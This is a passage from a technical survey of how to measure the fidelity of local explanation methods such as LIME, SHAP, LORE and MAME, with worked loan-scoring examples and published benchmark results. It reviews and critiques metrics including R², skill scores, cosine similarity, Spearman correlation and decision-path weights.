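Burger generalises the idea by letting the evaluator choose the baseline. If $D(g)$ is the surrogate's mean squared error and $D(r)$ that of a reference model $r$, the surrogate's skill is

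$$1-\frac{D(g)}{D(r)}.$$

The best surrogate that uses income alone, $0.25+0.5\times\text{income}$, would be a stricter reference than the average. Its mean squared error is 0.0225, against 0.01125 for the fitted surrogate. Adding debt and employment therefore halves the squared error, which gives the fitted surrogate a skill of 0.5. This skill score is more useful than the R² of 0.87, most of which comes from income.

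Burger also gives a reason for using squared error when the outputs are probabilities. Suppose outcomes occurred with the black box's probabilities, and a forecaster's loss were the squared difference between forecast and outcome. The squared difference between the black box's and the surrogate's outputs at an input would then equal the extra loss the forecaster should expect from using the surrogate instead of the black box.

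### When the reader sees only some of the features

People usually see a shortened explanation that lists only the most important features. Amparore, Perotti and Bajardi (2021), in *To trust or not to trust an explanation*, introduced local concordance to account for this. Their toolkit, LEAF, keeps only the $K$ features that the reader sees, then compares $g(x)$ with $f(x)$.

This matters especially for SHAP, whose attributions add up exactly to the model's output only if all of them are included. If every combination of answers is equally likely, the average score is 0.5 and our applicant's Shapley values are −0.325 for low income, −0.1125 for high debt, +0.0375 for long employment and zero for homeownership. Adding all four to the average gives the model's score of 0.1. Adding only income gives 0.175, for a local concordance of 0.925, and adding both income and debt gives 0.0625, for a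 concordance of 0.96.

Amparore and colleagues also measure what they call local fidelity, which is F1 over a synthetic neighbourhood like LIME's. In one case, a random forest predicts from personality traits whether someone often uses caffeine, and gives one person a score of 0.72. They show four of the ten features.

| Method | Local concordance | Local fidelity (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.949 | 0.375 |
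| LIME | 0.78 | 0.762 |

SHAP is better than LIME at the explained input and much worse around it. Amparore and colleagues point out that this F1 score favours LIME, because LIME fits its surrogate to that kind of neighbourhood. SHAP isn't designed to predict neighbours, so they had to convert its attributions into a linear model, and the 0.375 partly reflects that conversion. Still, anyone who uses SHAP's attributions to judge what the model would predict for a slightly different person is informally making the same conversion.

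### The five scores used for LORE

Guidotti and colleagues use five scores to evaluate LORE's surrogate tree, the rule it yields and its counterfactual rules, which are the ones describing changes that would reverse the decision:

- *Fidelity* compares the surrogate tree with the black box on the neighbours used to fit the tree.
- *l-fidelity* compares them on the inputs that the rule covers.
- *cl-fidelity* compares them on the inputs that the counterfactual rules cover.
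- *Hit* compares their labels for the explained input.
- *c-hit* compares their labels for an altered version of the explained input, changed just enough to satisfy a counterfactual rule.

The first three are F1 scores. Guidotti and colleagues tested whether local surrogates are worth the effort by comparing LORE with a single global tree fitted to the black box's labels for the whole test set.

| Dataset | Measure | LORE | Global tree |
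|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | Hit | 0.925 | 0.880 |
| German credit | Fidelity | 0.988 | 0.571 |
| German credit | l-fidelity | 0.920 | 0.824 |
| German credit | Tree depth | 4.95 | 6 |
| COMPAS | Hit | 0.942 | 0.902 |
| COMPAS | Fidelity | 0.992 | 0.935 |
| COMPAS | l-fidelity | 0.937 | 0.857 |
| COMPAS | Tree depth | 4.72 | 12 |

Much of the apparent advantage of local surrogates, 0.988 against 0.571, may come from the scoring. The paper defines the global tree's hit rate as its label agreement with the black box on the test set, and its fidelity as its F1 on the same set. So 0.880 and 0.571 seem to describe the same predictions for the same 200 people. For example, if the tree and the black box disagreed about 24 people and agreed on a positive label for only 16, label agreement would be 176/200 and F1 would be 32/56. LORE's 0.988 comes from neighbours that the method deliberately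 balances between the two labels.

The hit rates are a fairer comparison because both methods were tested on the same people. LORE's advantage is 4.5 percentage points, or 9 people in 200. If it holds up, this is a real advantage, particularly since the global tree was trained on data that included those people. Guidotti and colleagues describe the figures as averages over several black boxes. However, 0.925 is also the hit rate they report elsewhere for the random forest alone, and the hit rates for their other two black boxes were 0.980 and 1.00, so the comparison may cover only one model.

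They also compared LORE's hit rate with LIME's on three black boxes and three datasets, using whichever number of features between two and ten worked best for LIME. LORE did better in six of the nine cases. Its largest lead was 0.941 to 0.826, for a random forest on COMPAS, and its largest deficit was 0.918 to 0.998, for a neural network on the Adult census data.

In the earlier comparison of neighbourhoods, LORE's hit rate was 96% but its c-hit rate only 59%. A surrogate can evidently reproduce a decision much more easily than it can predict what would reverse it, and a refused applicant may care more about the second. LEAF has a graded version of this test for linear surrogates, called prescriptivity. It moves the explained input to the nearest point $x'$ where the surrogate gives exactly 0.5, and computes

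$$\max\bigl(0,\;1-2\,\lvert f(x')-0.5\rvert\bigr).$$

In one example, a model gave a fictional patient a heart-risk score of 0.81. Changing three features as the surrogate indicated lowered the model's score to about 0.49, which gives a prescriptivity of about 0.98. In the caffeine case, SHAP had better prescriptivity than LIME despite a much lower F1, so a surrogate can match the model poorly across the neighbourhood and still indicate which changes lead towards the boundary.

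### Explanations that have no surrogate

A rule such as "low income, so decline" doesn't need a surrogate, because it already implies a prediction for every input that meets its conditions. Its precision is the share of those inputs that get the stated label from the black box, and its coverage is the share of all inputs that meet the conditions. On the sixteen loan applicants:

| Rule | Precision | Coverage |
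|---|---|---|
| High debt, so decline | 50% | 50% |
| Low income, so decline | 100% | 50% |
| Low income and high debt, so decline | 100% | 25% |
| All four of our applicant's answers, so decline | 100% | 6% |

Precision alone is easy to maximise, since a rule that describes only one person is always right about that person, but such a rule has low coverage. Anchors, a rule-based successor to LIME, aims for at least 95% precision. Guidotti and colleagues found that LORE's rules had about the same precision as those from Anchors and consistently higher coverage.

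Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, extended the idea beyond rules. They ask whether inputs that share an explanation also share a prediction, and they distinguish two versions of the question. Let $e(x)$ be the explanation for $x$, and draw $x'$ from the population of interest. Then

$$\text{consistency}(x)=\Pr\bigl(\hat f(x')=\hat f(x)\,\big|\,e(x')=e(x)\bigr),$$

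$$\text{sufficiency}(x)=\Pr\bigl(\hat f(x')=\hat f(x)\,\big|\,e(x)\text{ is true of }x'\bigr).$$

For a rule, sufficiency is the same as precision. Consistency and sufficiency can differ, however. Suppose an explanation method gives "high debt" as the reason only to applicants with both low income and high debt, and gives other reasons to everyone else. The tree declines everyone who receives this explanation, so the explanation's consistency is 1. Its sufficiency is only 0.5, because the tree approves half of all applicants with high debt, and someone who saw only the refusal notices would not know about those approvals.

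To estimate either quantity from $n$ sampled inputs, the evaluator takes each input in turn, finds the other sampled inputs that share its explanation, and calculates what fraction of them have the same label. The estimate is the average of those fractions:

$$\widehat M=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \mathbb{1}[N_i>1]\,\frac{N_i^{\text{same}}-1}{N_i-1},$$

where $N_i$ is the number of samples, including input $i$, that share its explanation, and $N_i^{\text{same}}$ is the number of those with the same label as input $i$. For sufficiency, "share" means that the explanation is true of them.

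An input whose explanation is unique contributes zero to the estimate, so the estimate is too low when there are many possible explanations. Dasgupta and colleagues demonstrated this with decision trees that explained themselves, so that the true score was 1. A tree with 64 leaves needed very few samples for an accurate estimate, but one with 2,048 leaves needed 4,300 samples to get an estimate of even 0.9. They also proved that if every explanation is unique, no estimation method can distinguish a perfect explainer from one that scores 0.5.

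They then tested four ways of highlighting words in film reviews to explain a linear classifier. The last column is the share of explanations that occurred only once.

| Highlighted words | Consistency | Sufficiency | Unique explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word with the largest weight in the model | 0.69 | 0.71 | 50% |
| Words chosen by Anchors | 0.54 | 0.61 | 44% |
| The first word | 0.37 | 0.48 | 39% |
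| Every word | 0.00 | 0.00 | 100% |

The ranking of the first three is sensible. Highlighting every word should score 1 by definition, but each review is different, so every explanation is unique and the estimate is 0. A low estimate can mean either a bad explanation or too little data, and an evaluator needs the share of unique explanations to tell which.

SHAP has the same difficulty. Its consistency is perfect in theory, because the attributions add up to the output, less a constant, and so determine the label. But on the Adult data the estimate was only 0.02, because hardly any two people had identical attributions. Grouping similar explanations raised the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.95, depending on whether the researchers grouped them by rounded values, signs or the order of the features. An explanation can also be perfectly consistent without giving any reason for the model's score,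 as it would be if it consisted only of that score.

Both quantities depend on the population. Dasgupta and colleagues split the Adult data into two groups with different shares of high earners. Anchors had the highest consistency in one group (0.934), while SHAP had the highest in the other (0.885). A lender that starts to attract different applicants would have to measure both quantities again.

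### Applying a stored explanation to a new input

All the measures so far test an explanation at or near the input it explains. In *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020) test whether it also works for inputs that have not been explained. For each unseen input, they find the closest explained input, apply its linear model to the unseen one, and calculate R² against the black box's predictions across the whole test set. They call this generalized fidelity.

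Using the surrogate from the closest stored case to predict a new case is a harder test, and a surrogate can fail it even if it matches the model exactly in its own neighbourhood. For example, the surrogate $0.1+0.3\times\text{debt}$ reproduces the loan tree exactly among low-income applicants. Suppose the closest stored case is a low-income applicant with $\text{debt}=0$, and the new applicant differs only in having a high income. The surrogate gives the new applicant 0.1, while the tree gives 0.9.

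The test suits methods that summarise a dataset with a few explanations. Ramamurthy and colleagues' own method, MAME, gradually merges the explanations of similar inputs until one covers the whole dataset. They compared it with two alternatives, one that clusters finished LIME explanations and one that picks representative ones. On four classification datasets with neural networks as black boxes, MAME had higher generalized fidelity than both when only a few explanations were allowed. On a fifth dataset, a regression problem, MAME and the clustering method did about equally well.

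Ramamurthy and colleagues also had people predict the model's output in place of the surrogate. They showed 30 data scientists a summary of a loan model and asked them to guess the repayment probability it would give particular applicants. With MAME's summary, the mean squared error was about 0.036, so guesses were typically off by about 0.19. The error was higher with the other two summaries. MAME's summary also showed the model's average prediction for each of four groups of applicants, so participants could do well by picking the right group and repeating its average.

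### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent methods improve R² mostly by changing where the samples lie or by replacing the linear surrogate with a more flexible one. The averages below cover all the models or classes each paper tested.

| Method | Black boxes | Surrogate | R² for LIME | R² for the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABLE | 18 neural networks | Logistic regression on points beside the boundary | 0.50 | 0.91 |
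| Tilia | Random forests on 8 datasets | Shallow decision tree | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| NDT-LIME | Neural networks on 8 datasets | Neural decision tree | 0.51 | 0.75 |

*ABLE* (Khadka, Lei and colleagues, 2025) starts with 150 points close to the explained input. For each one, it searches for a minimal change that flips the black box's label, then for a minimal change that flips it back. This gives a pair of points just on either side of the decision boundary, and ABLE fits its surrogate to all the pairs. It had the highest R² for 16 of the 18 networks. For one network on the Covertype data, which classifies forest land, ABLE reached 0.972 and LIME 0.026. The two networks where ABLE did not have the highest R² were both TabNet models, a type of neural network designed for tables. On the Adult data, LIME scored 0.946 with TabNet and ABLE at most 0.874.

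Khadka and colleagues calculated R² on points held out from training, but drew those points from each method's own neighbourhood. ABLE's points lay within a radius of 0.2 of the explained input, while LIME's were spread more widely, so the two scores measure fidelity over different regions. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap between them, since widening ABLE's radius to 1.0 lowered its average R² only from 0.908 to 0.890. The best version of ABLE, which scored 0.91, needs the network's gradients. Only the weakest version works from queries alone, so the relevant figure for a true black box is 0.83.

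*Tilia* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) keeps LIME's sampling but replaces the linear model with a decision tree between two and ten levels deep, choosing the depth by cross-validation. R² improved most on the iris flower dataset, where it rose from 0.17 to 0.99 for one class. A tree surrogate would also help with the loan tree, since it could reproduce all sixteen scores exactly. But a tree with ten levels can have over a thousand leaves, and although a reader only has to follow one path, that path may contain ten conditions.

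The improvement also depended on the samples. When Li and colleagues used the tree in two LIME variants that choose their samples more selectively, R² fell or barely changed. With CALIME, a variant that generates samples consistent with the causal relationships between features, R² dropped from 0.94 to 0.76 on a diabetes dataset.

*Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (Bouyahia and Kalogeratos, 2026) instead uses a neural decision tree as the surrogate. This kind of tree replaces each yes/no split with a gradual transition, so gradient descent can adjust all the splits together. The method, NDT-LIME, first fits an ordinary tree to the neighbourhood and then fine-tunes it this way.

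| Dataset | Linear surrogate | Ordinary tree | Neural decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing | 0.297 | 0.890 | 0.960 |
| Diabetes | 0.886 | 0.562 | 0.920 |
| Wine | 0.321 | 0.395 | 0.518 |
| Ames Housing | 0.865 | 0.506 | 0.713 |

Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measured R² on perturbed samples around each input, and the neural tree scored highest on seven of the eight datasets. A flexible surrogate can score well partly by memorising its training samples. That is less likely to be the main explanation here, because the linear model beat the ordinary tree by a wide margin on Diabetes and Ames Housing, where a tree that had memorised the samples would have won. These two results also show that a more flexible surrogate isn't always better. An evaluator can fit both a linear model and a tree and compare them on the same fresh samples. If the linear model does as well, it is preferable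 because it is easier to read.

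## Using cosine similarity on outputs and on feature weights

Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For vectors $a$ and $b$ with $d$ entries each, it is

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{d} a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} a_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d} b_i^2}}.$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Length has no effect, so (1, 2) and (10, 20) have a cosine of 1. Reversing every sign in one vector reverses the sign of the cosine. The cosine is undefined if either vector contains only zeros, as would happen with LIME's explanations when a narrow kernel makes every coefficient zero.

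The property of cosine similarity most likely to mislead an evaluator is that it can't fall below 0 when neither vector has a negative entry. Even unrelated vectors then tend to score well. For example, two long lists of random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75.

Papers use cosine similarity for three comparisons. Comparing a surrogate's outputs with the black box's outputs tests external fidelity. Comparing an attribution with the known weights of a transparent model tests internal fidelity. Comparing repeated explanations of the same input tests stability, which is a separate property from fidelity.

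### Comparing outputs

The linear surrogate fitted earlier gives our applicant an approval score of 0.25, while the loan tree gives 0.1. As probabilities of approval and refusal, the outputs are (0.25, 0.75) and (0.1, 0.9), and their cosine is

$$\frac{0.1\times0.25+0.9\times0.75}{\sqrt{0.1^2+0.9^2}\;\sqrt{0.25^2+0.75^2}}=\frac{0.700}{0.716}=0.978.$$

If a tree gives an applicant a 0.1 probability of approval and a surrogate gives 0.25, the cosine similarity between their outputs is 0.98, although the surrogate's approval probability is 2.5 times too high. The two large refusal probabilities contribute 0.675 of the 0.700 in the numerator, so the error in the small approval probabilities has little effect. The cosine can be high even when the two models make opposite decisions. If the tree gives 0.4 and the surrogate gives 0.6, the tree declines the applicant and the surrogate approves, but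 the cosine is 0.92.

An evaluator can also put each model's approval scores for all sixteen possible applicants into a vector. The table compares the cosine similarity of these vectors with their Pearson correlation and with R².

| Surrogate | Cosine | Pearson correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted linear model | 0.983 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 0.49 or 0.51 by income | 0.872 | 0.86 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 for everyone | 0.864 | Undefined | 0.00 |
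| 0.1 for everyone | 0.864 | Undefined | −1.88 |
| Homeowner surrogate | 0.773 | 0.00 | −0.74 |

In this example, a surrogate that gives everyone 0.5 scores 0.864 despite explaining nothing. Giving everyone 0.1 produces the same score, because cosine similarity ignores vector length. Against that baseline, a score of 0.983 is less impressive than it sounds.

Subtracting each vector's mean before taking the cosine fixes this. The result is the Pearson correlation:

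$$r=\cos\bigl(f-\bar f,\;g-\bar g\bigr).$$

Centering turns a constant surrogate's outputs into a vector of zeros, so its correlation is undefined. An evaluator should count that as a failure, since dropping undefined scores from an average would hide the worst surrogates. Correlation still ignores scale, so an evaluator should report R² or RMSE with it.

The means must be taken over many applicants. If they were taken over a single applicant's two class probabilities, the second calculation would always give 1 when the labels match and −1 when they don't (unless one of the models gives exactly 0.5), so it would only repeat the hit score.

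Two common alternatives compare the probabilities directly. Squared error is the simpler. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(f\,\|\,g)=\sum_c f_c\,\ln\frac{f_c}{g_c},$$

where $f_c$ and $g_c$ are the probabilities that the black box and the surrogate give class $c$. It is zero for a perfect match and has no upper limit. Here are the three measures for our applicant:

| Surrogate | Cosine | KL divergence | Squared error |
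|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted linear model | 0.978 | 0.072 | 0.0225 |
| 0.5 for everyone | 0.781 | 0.368 | 0.1600 |

The constant's divergence is about five times as large as the fitted model's, and its squared error is about seven times as large. KL divergence is useful when small probabilities matter. Suppose a black box gives a 1% chance of fraud and a surrogate gives 0.01%. The cosine is 0.99995 and the squared error is about 0.0001, but the divergence is 0.036, half that of our applicant's surrogate. However, the divergence is infinite if the surrogate gives zero probability to an outcome to which the black box gives a positive probability. It is also undefined when a linear surrogate predicts a negative probability, which can easily happen, so squared error is the safer default for a loan decision.

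Cosine makes more sense when there are many classes. If the black box is certain of one class out of $K$ and an uninformative surrogate gives every class the same probability, the cosine between their outputs is $1/\sqrt K$. This is 0.71 for two classes but only 0.03 for a thousand, so the uninformative surrogate no longer gets a good score. Cosine also suits embeddings, the vectors many models use to represent texts or images, when the application compares them by direction. Scoring a constant vector for comparison is still useful, because embeddings of unrelated inputs can point in similar directions.

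Researchers seem to rarely publish cosine similarity between outputs as a fidelity score. DFKI's catalogue lists measures that researchers have used to compare a surrogate's outputs with a black box's. These include accuracy, squared error, Pearson correlation and KL divergence, but not cosine similarity.

### Comparing repeated explanations

LIME draws random samples, so two runs on the same input can give different weights. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos measure this by explaining an input $R$ times and averaging the cosine over all pairs of explanations. They call the result stability and measure fidelity separately, using R². A method that always attributes a refusal to homeownership would have a perfect stability of 1, even though the loan tree never tests that feature.

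Bouyahia and Kalogeratos also define regularity as the average cosine between an input's explanation and those of its nearest real neighbours. High regularity isn't always desirable. For someone who differs from our applicant only in having a high income, the Shapley values are +0.325 for income, −0.0375 for debt, +0.1125 for employment and zero for homeownership. The cosine between these values and our applicant's, where income counts against approval, is −0.81. Both explanations are exactly right, because the tree treats the two applicants differently. Such scores can therefore be negative, although Bouyahia and Kalogeratos give a range of 0 to 1 for both measures.

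### Which weights are the true ones?

Even when a model's weights are known, there may be more than one vector to compare an attribution with. Suppose the lender replaces the tree with a scorecard that uses the fitted surrogate's formula. The scorecard is completely transparent, but at least three different vectors could serve as the true explanation of our applicant's score of 0.25. The last column compares each with the applicant's Shapley values, assuming that every combination of answers is equally common.

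| Candidate for the truth | Income | Debt | Employment | Home | Cosine with Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | −0.85 |
| Weight × value | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.28 |
| Weight × difference from average | −0.25 | −0.075 | 0.075 | 0 | 1.00 |

The weights describe how the score would change if an answer changed, and a higher income would raise it. The last row describes how this applicant's answers moved the score away from the average, and a low income reduced it. Both descriptions are correct, yet the cosine between them is −0.85. An evaluator who gets a cosine like that has probably compared explanations that measure different things.

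Taking absolute values would raise the −0.85 to exactly 1. This is reasonable if the explanation is only meant to show which features mattered most. But it also hides whether a feature helped or hurt the applicant, so a refusal notice could list long employment as a reason for refusal without lowering the explanation's score. Making every entry positive also raises the score of a bad explanation. With many features, two unrelated lists of normally distributed weights have a cosine near 0, or about 0.64 after taking absolute values.

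The cosine between feature weights also depends on the units of each feature. Suppose a model adds 0.01 to a score for every thousand dollars of income and subtracts 0.1 for every late payment. An explanation that gets late payments right but gives income no weight has a cosine of 0.995 with the model's weights. If the lender measures income in hundreds of thousands of dollars instead, the model's income weight becomes 1 and the cosine falls to 0.10, even though the model's predictions and the explanation's mistake are the same.

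Multiplying each weight by the feature's value removes the units, but the answer then depends on which value counts as zero. In the scorecard, low income and high debt are both zero, so they appear to contribute nothing. If the lender records low income and high debt as 1 instead, the same scorecard becomes

$$\text{score}=0.75-0.5\times\text{low income}-0.15\times\text{high debt}+0.15\times\text{employment}.$$

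It gives every applicant the same score as before, but our applicant's contributions become −0.5, −0.15 and +0.15. Their cosine with the Shapley values rises from 0.28 to 1. Measuring each feature as a difference from its average avoids both problems, if the evaluator states which population the average comes from.

Cosine similarity also depends mostly on the largest entries. An explanation that includes only income has a cosine of 0.92 with the scorecard's weights, although it leaves out two of the three features the model uses.

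### Guidotti's synthetic classifiers

Guidotti (2021), in *Evaluating local explanation methods on ground truth*, proposes generating artificial classifiers whose reasons are known from the start, so that an evaluator doesn't have to rely on external fidelity. Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, describes how this works for numerical features:

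1. Generate a mathematical expression, such as a polynomial that may include sines and cosines, and a set of inputs labelled by it.
2. For the input $x$ to explain, find the closest point $x^*$ on the decision boundary.
3. Calculate the derivative of the expression with respect to each feature at $x^*$. These derivatives are the true weights.

An evaluator can then take the cosine between the derivatives and an attribution. Guidotti has other generators for rules, images and text.

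The approach makes large tests easy to run. In *Explanations Go Linear*, Piaggesi, Guidotti and colleagues (2025) used it to generate five rule-based and five linear classifiers at each of five sizes, from 4 to 64 features, and explained 2,048 inputs for each classifier. At most 16 features were informative, so the largest classifiers had 48 features that an explanation should ignore.

Defining the truth as a derivative is the same choice as using the weights in the scorecard example, and it has the same consequence. Carmichael and Scheirer (2021) object in *A Framework for Evaluating Post Hoc Feature-Additive Explainers* that a feature's derivative can be negative while its contribution to the decision is positive. An explainer that reports contributions, as SHAP does, would be scored down for a correct answer. That is a good reason not to judge SHAP by derivatives, but it doesn't rule them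 out for a method that claims to estimate local slopes.

Rahnama has a different objection, which he calls the blame problem. If an evaluator trains a new model on data from the generator, the model may learn something other than the generating expression. The evaluator could then wrongly blame the explanation for a low score that the model caused. DFKI similarly warns about models that pick up spurious correlations. The problem doesn't arise if the evaluator explains the generated classifier itself, as Guidotti originally intended.

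Implementation details can matter as much as either objection. The Python library teex includes a version of Guidotti's generator for feature weights. As its guide, *Generating data with available g.t. feature importance explanations*, explains, the library rescales the derivatives of each feature to between −1 and 1 across whichever inputs it is explaining at the time. The guide's own example shows what can go wrong. These are the "true" weights it gives for a single input to a single classifier:

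| Inputs explained together | Weights for the first input |
|---|---|
| 100 | (1, 1, 0.19, −0.30) |
| 10 | (1, 1, 1, −1) |
| 1 | (1, 1, 1, 1) |

An explanation that matched one of the last two rows perfectly would have a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with the other. Anyone using the library for this purpose should therefore compare explanations with the unrescaled derivatives.

### Carmichael and Scheirer's additive models

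Carmichael and Scheirer use contributions as the truth instead of derivatives. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, build models that are sums of separate effects,

$$F(x)=\sum_j f_j(x_{D_j}),$$

where each effect $f_j$ uses only the features in the set $D_j$. The value of $f_j$ for the explained input is that effect's true contribution. It can be as complicated as the researchers like, since they only need to read off its value.

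Some effects combine several features, but the explainers give one number per feature, so the researchers group effects that share features and compare totals. If the model has a joint effect of features 1 and 2, they add the explainer's contributions for 1 and 2 and compare the sum with the value of that effect. This is a fair way to test the explainers, but it is less informative when features interact. In the loan tree, the effects of debt and employment both depend on income, so all three features would form one group. An explanation could then swap the contributions of debt and employment without lowering its score.

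The researchers also convert the explanations to a common form. LIME standardises features before fitting its linear model, so they divide each coefficient by the feature's standard deviation and multiply the result by the feature's value. SHAP measures contributions relative to an average, so they add the average back.

The researchers tested five explainers on 2,000 synthetic models, measuring error with cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity) and Euclidean (straight-line) distance. Errors grew with the number of features in the model, the number of interactions, and the number of features in each interaction. SHAP did best overall. Whether LIME or MAPLE did better depended on the distance used. MAPLE fits a linear model to real records that a tree ensemble treats as similar to the input. LIME failed to explain many of the larger models, and the ones it did explain were simpler, which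 is the only reason it seemed to improve as features were added.

The study then used two kinds of model trained on real data: generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up smooth curves, and neural networks with the same additive structure. The table shows the study's average cosine distances converted to similarities.

| Dataset | Model | LIME | MAPLE | SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | GAM | 0.291 | 0.348 | 0.999 |
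| Boston housing | Neural network | 0.818 | 0.569 | 0.999 |
| COMPAS | GAM | 0.219 | 0.137 | 1.000 |
| COMPAS | Neural network | 0.938 | 0.726 | 0.999 |
| FICO home loans | GAM | 0.051 | 0.038 | 0.997 |
| FICO home loans | Neural network | 0.807 | 0.730 | 0.999 |
| MNIST digits | Neural network | 0.747 | 0.682 | 0.951 |

The test mostly measures how accurately SHAP's software estimates the quantity it is designed to estimate, so SHAP's near-perfect scores are not very surprising. When a model is a sum of separate effects and SHAP fills in unknown features independently, the Shapley value of a feature with its own effect is exactly that effect minus its average. Adding the average back gives the researchers' definition of the truth. For a group of interacting features, the sum of their Shapley values matches their joint effect in the same way.

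LIME is at a disadvantage for the opposite reason. For an effect of $x^2$ at $x=3$, the true contribution is 9, but a perfect local slope is 6, and multiplying that slope by $x$ gives 18. A reader who wants contributions should still prefer SHAP on this evidence, but the low LIME scores don't show that LIME gets the slopes wrong.

Carmichael and Scheirer also checked whether explainers that reproduced the model's predictions better had more accurate contributions. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.2 for the GAM on the FICO data to 1.0 for the neural network on COMPAS. They conclude that an explainer can predict accurately without giving faithful reasons. This fits the distinction between external and internal fidelity. However, each correlation seems to be based on only four or five explainers, so the results are weak evidence of how often this happens.

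### When the choice of metric changes the verdict

An example shows how much similarity metrics can disagree. Suppose the true contributions of three features are (0.9, 0.2, 0.1). The example uses cosine similarity, Euclidean distance and Spearman's rank correlation, which compares only the order of the features.

| Explanation | Cosine | Spearman | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1, 0.2) | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
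| (0.4, 0.3, 0.2) | 0.88 | 1.0 | 0.52 |
| (0.09, 0.02, 0.01) | 1.00 | 1.0 | 0.83 |

The first explanation is closest to the true numbers but swaps the order of the two minor features. The second has the right order but badly understates the most important feature. The third has the right proportions, but every number is off by a factor of ten.

In *Can local explanation techniques explain linear additive models?*, Rahnama, Bütepage and colleagues (2023) compared three explanation techniques on 40 tabular datasets, half for regression and half for classification. The techniques were LIME and SHAP, with 5,000 samples each, and local permutation importance (LPI), which replaces a feature's value with values from other records and averages the change in output. The models they explained were linear regression, which adds up one term per feature, and logistic regression and naive Bayes, which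 do the same once their probabilities are converted to log odds (the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities). For linear and logistic regression, the true score of a feature is its weight times its value.

These are the average similarities for logistic regression under two common ways of scaling the features. Standardising gives each feature a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while min–max scaling rescales each feature to a range of 0 to 1. The researchers converted Euclidean distance to a similarity, so higher values are better throughout.

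| Scaling | Metric | LIME | SHAP | LPI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised | Spearman | 0.258 | 0.212 | 0.237 |
| Standardised | Cosine | 0.008 | 0.036 | 0.253 |
| Standardised | Euclidean | 0.495 | 0.503 | 0.484 |
| Min–max | Spearman | 0.165 | 0.239 | 0.067 |
| Min–max | Cosine | 0.117 | 0.119 | 0.059 |
| Min–max | Euclidean | 0.512 | 0.505 | 0.489 |

With standardised features, a different method scores best on each metric. Min–max scaling changes which method is best on each of the three metrics, although it barely affected the models' accuracy. Many of the gaps are small, and the researchers found no statistically significant difference between the three methods for logistic regression (p = 0.83). The table is therefore better evidence against choosing an explainer from one such average than for any of these methods being the best.

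The cosine figures need caution. For linear regression, Rahnama and colleagues report an average Spearman correlation of 0.92 for SHAP, which they count as a pass, but an average cosine of only 0.075. On standardised features the average value is zero, so SHAP's attributions should be almost identical to weight times value, and their cosine should be close to 1, as it was for Carmichael and Scheirer. The low cosine is probably due to the signs of the values. Rahnama and colleagues say they compared absolute values, but they report an average cosine of −0.342 for LPI, which is impossible if neither vector has negative entries. LPI subtracts the original output from the altered one, so for a linear model its values are those of SHAP with the signs reversed. The cosine calculation evidently kept some signs, so the low scores may reveal little about the explanations.

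Rahnama and colleagues recommend Spearman's correlation for tabular data because people usually see features listed in order of importance, and Rahnama suggests that cosine may suit text and images better. They acknowledge that a model with many irrelevant features will have a long tail of features in random order, which lowers the rank correlation of every method. That tail barely affects cosine similarity because its values are so small. The better choice therefore depends on what the reader sees. If a refusal notice lists reasons in order, their order should count, but a bar chart of attributions also shows their relative sizes, which rank correlation can't check.

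## Reading off the features a decision tree used

A linear model has a weight for every feature, and an evaluator can compare an attribution with those weights. A decision tree has no such weights, but it does have a decision path, the sequence of tests that an input passes between the root and a leaf. Extracting the path features takes four steps:

1. Start at the root and read which feature it tests.
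2. Record the feature, the test and the result, then follow the matching branch.
3. Repeat until the branch ends in a leaf, and check that the leaf holds the output to be explained.
4. Keep each recorded feature once.

For the refused applicant, the tree tests income (low), then debt (high), and ends at 0.1, so the path features are income and debt.

Paths through larger trees often test the same feature more than once. Even one small published tree for predicting whether someone will reoffend does this. For a 20-year-old with two prior offences and no juvenile crimes, it tests whether the person has fewer than four priors, is 25 or younger, has any juvenile crimes, and has at least two priors. These four tests involve three path features, and the two tests of prior offences combine into a range of two to three. Software also often splits a categorical feature such as region into a separate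 yes/no column for each value. An evaluator should merge those columns if the explanation treats region as one feature.

### Turning the path into weights

A list of the features on the path is enough to check an explanation that only lists features. To check an attribution's numbers or their order, the evaluator also needs a weight for each feature, which is zero for features off the path. Suppose the path has $T$ tests and test $t$ uses feature $j_t$. Let $I_t$ be the impurity at the node where test $t$ takes place and $\mu_t$ the average score there, with $t=T+1$ for the leaf. Impurity measures how mixed the outputs at a node are, and for scores it is usually their variance.

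| Weight of feature $j$ | Formula | Income | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 1 if $j$ is on the path | 1 | 1 |
| Share of appearances | $\frac1T\sum_t \mathbb{1}[j_t=j]$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Position | $1/\min\{t: j_t=j\}$ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Impurity reduction | $\sum_{t:\,j_t=j}(I_t-I_{t+1})$ | 0.0625 | 0.0225 |
| Change in average score | $\sum_{t:\,j_t=j}(\mu_{t+1}-\mu_t)$ | −0.25 | −0.15 |

The presence vector is (1, 1, 0, 0), in the order income, debt, employment, homeownership. There is no standard formula for position, so this is one simple choice. For the last two rows, we again assume that the four leaves are equally common, so the variance of the scores is 0.085 at the root, 0.0225 among low-income applicants and zero at the leaf. The reductions in variance are unweighted. Importance scores for a whole tree usually multiply each reduction by the share of training records that reach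 the node, which would halve the figure for debt.

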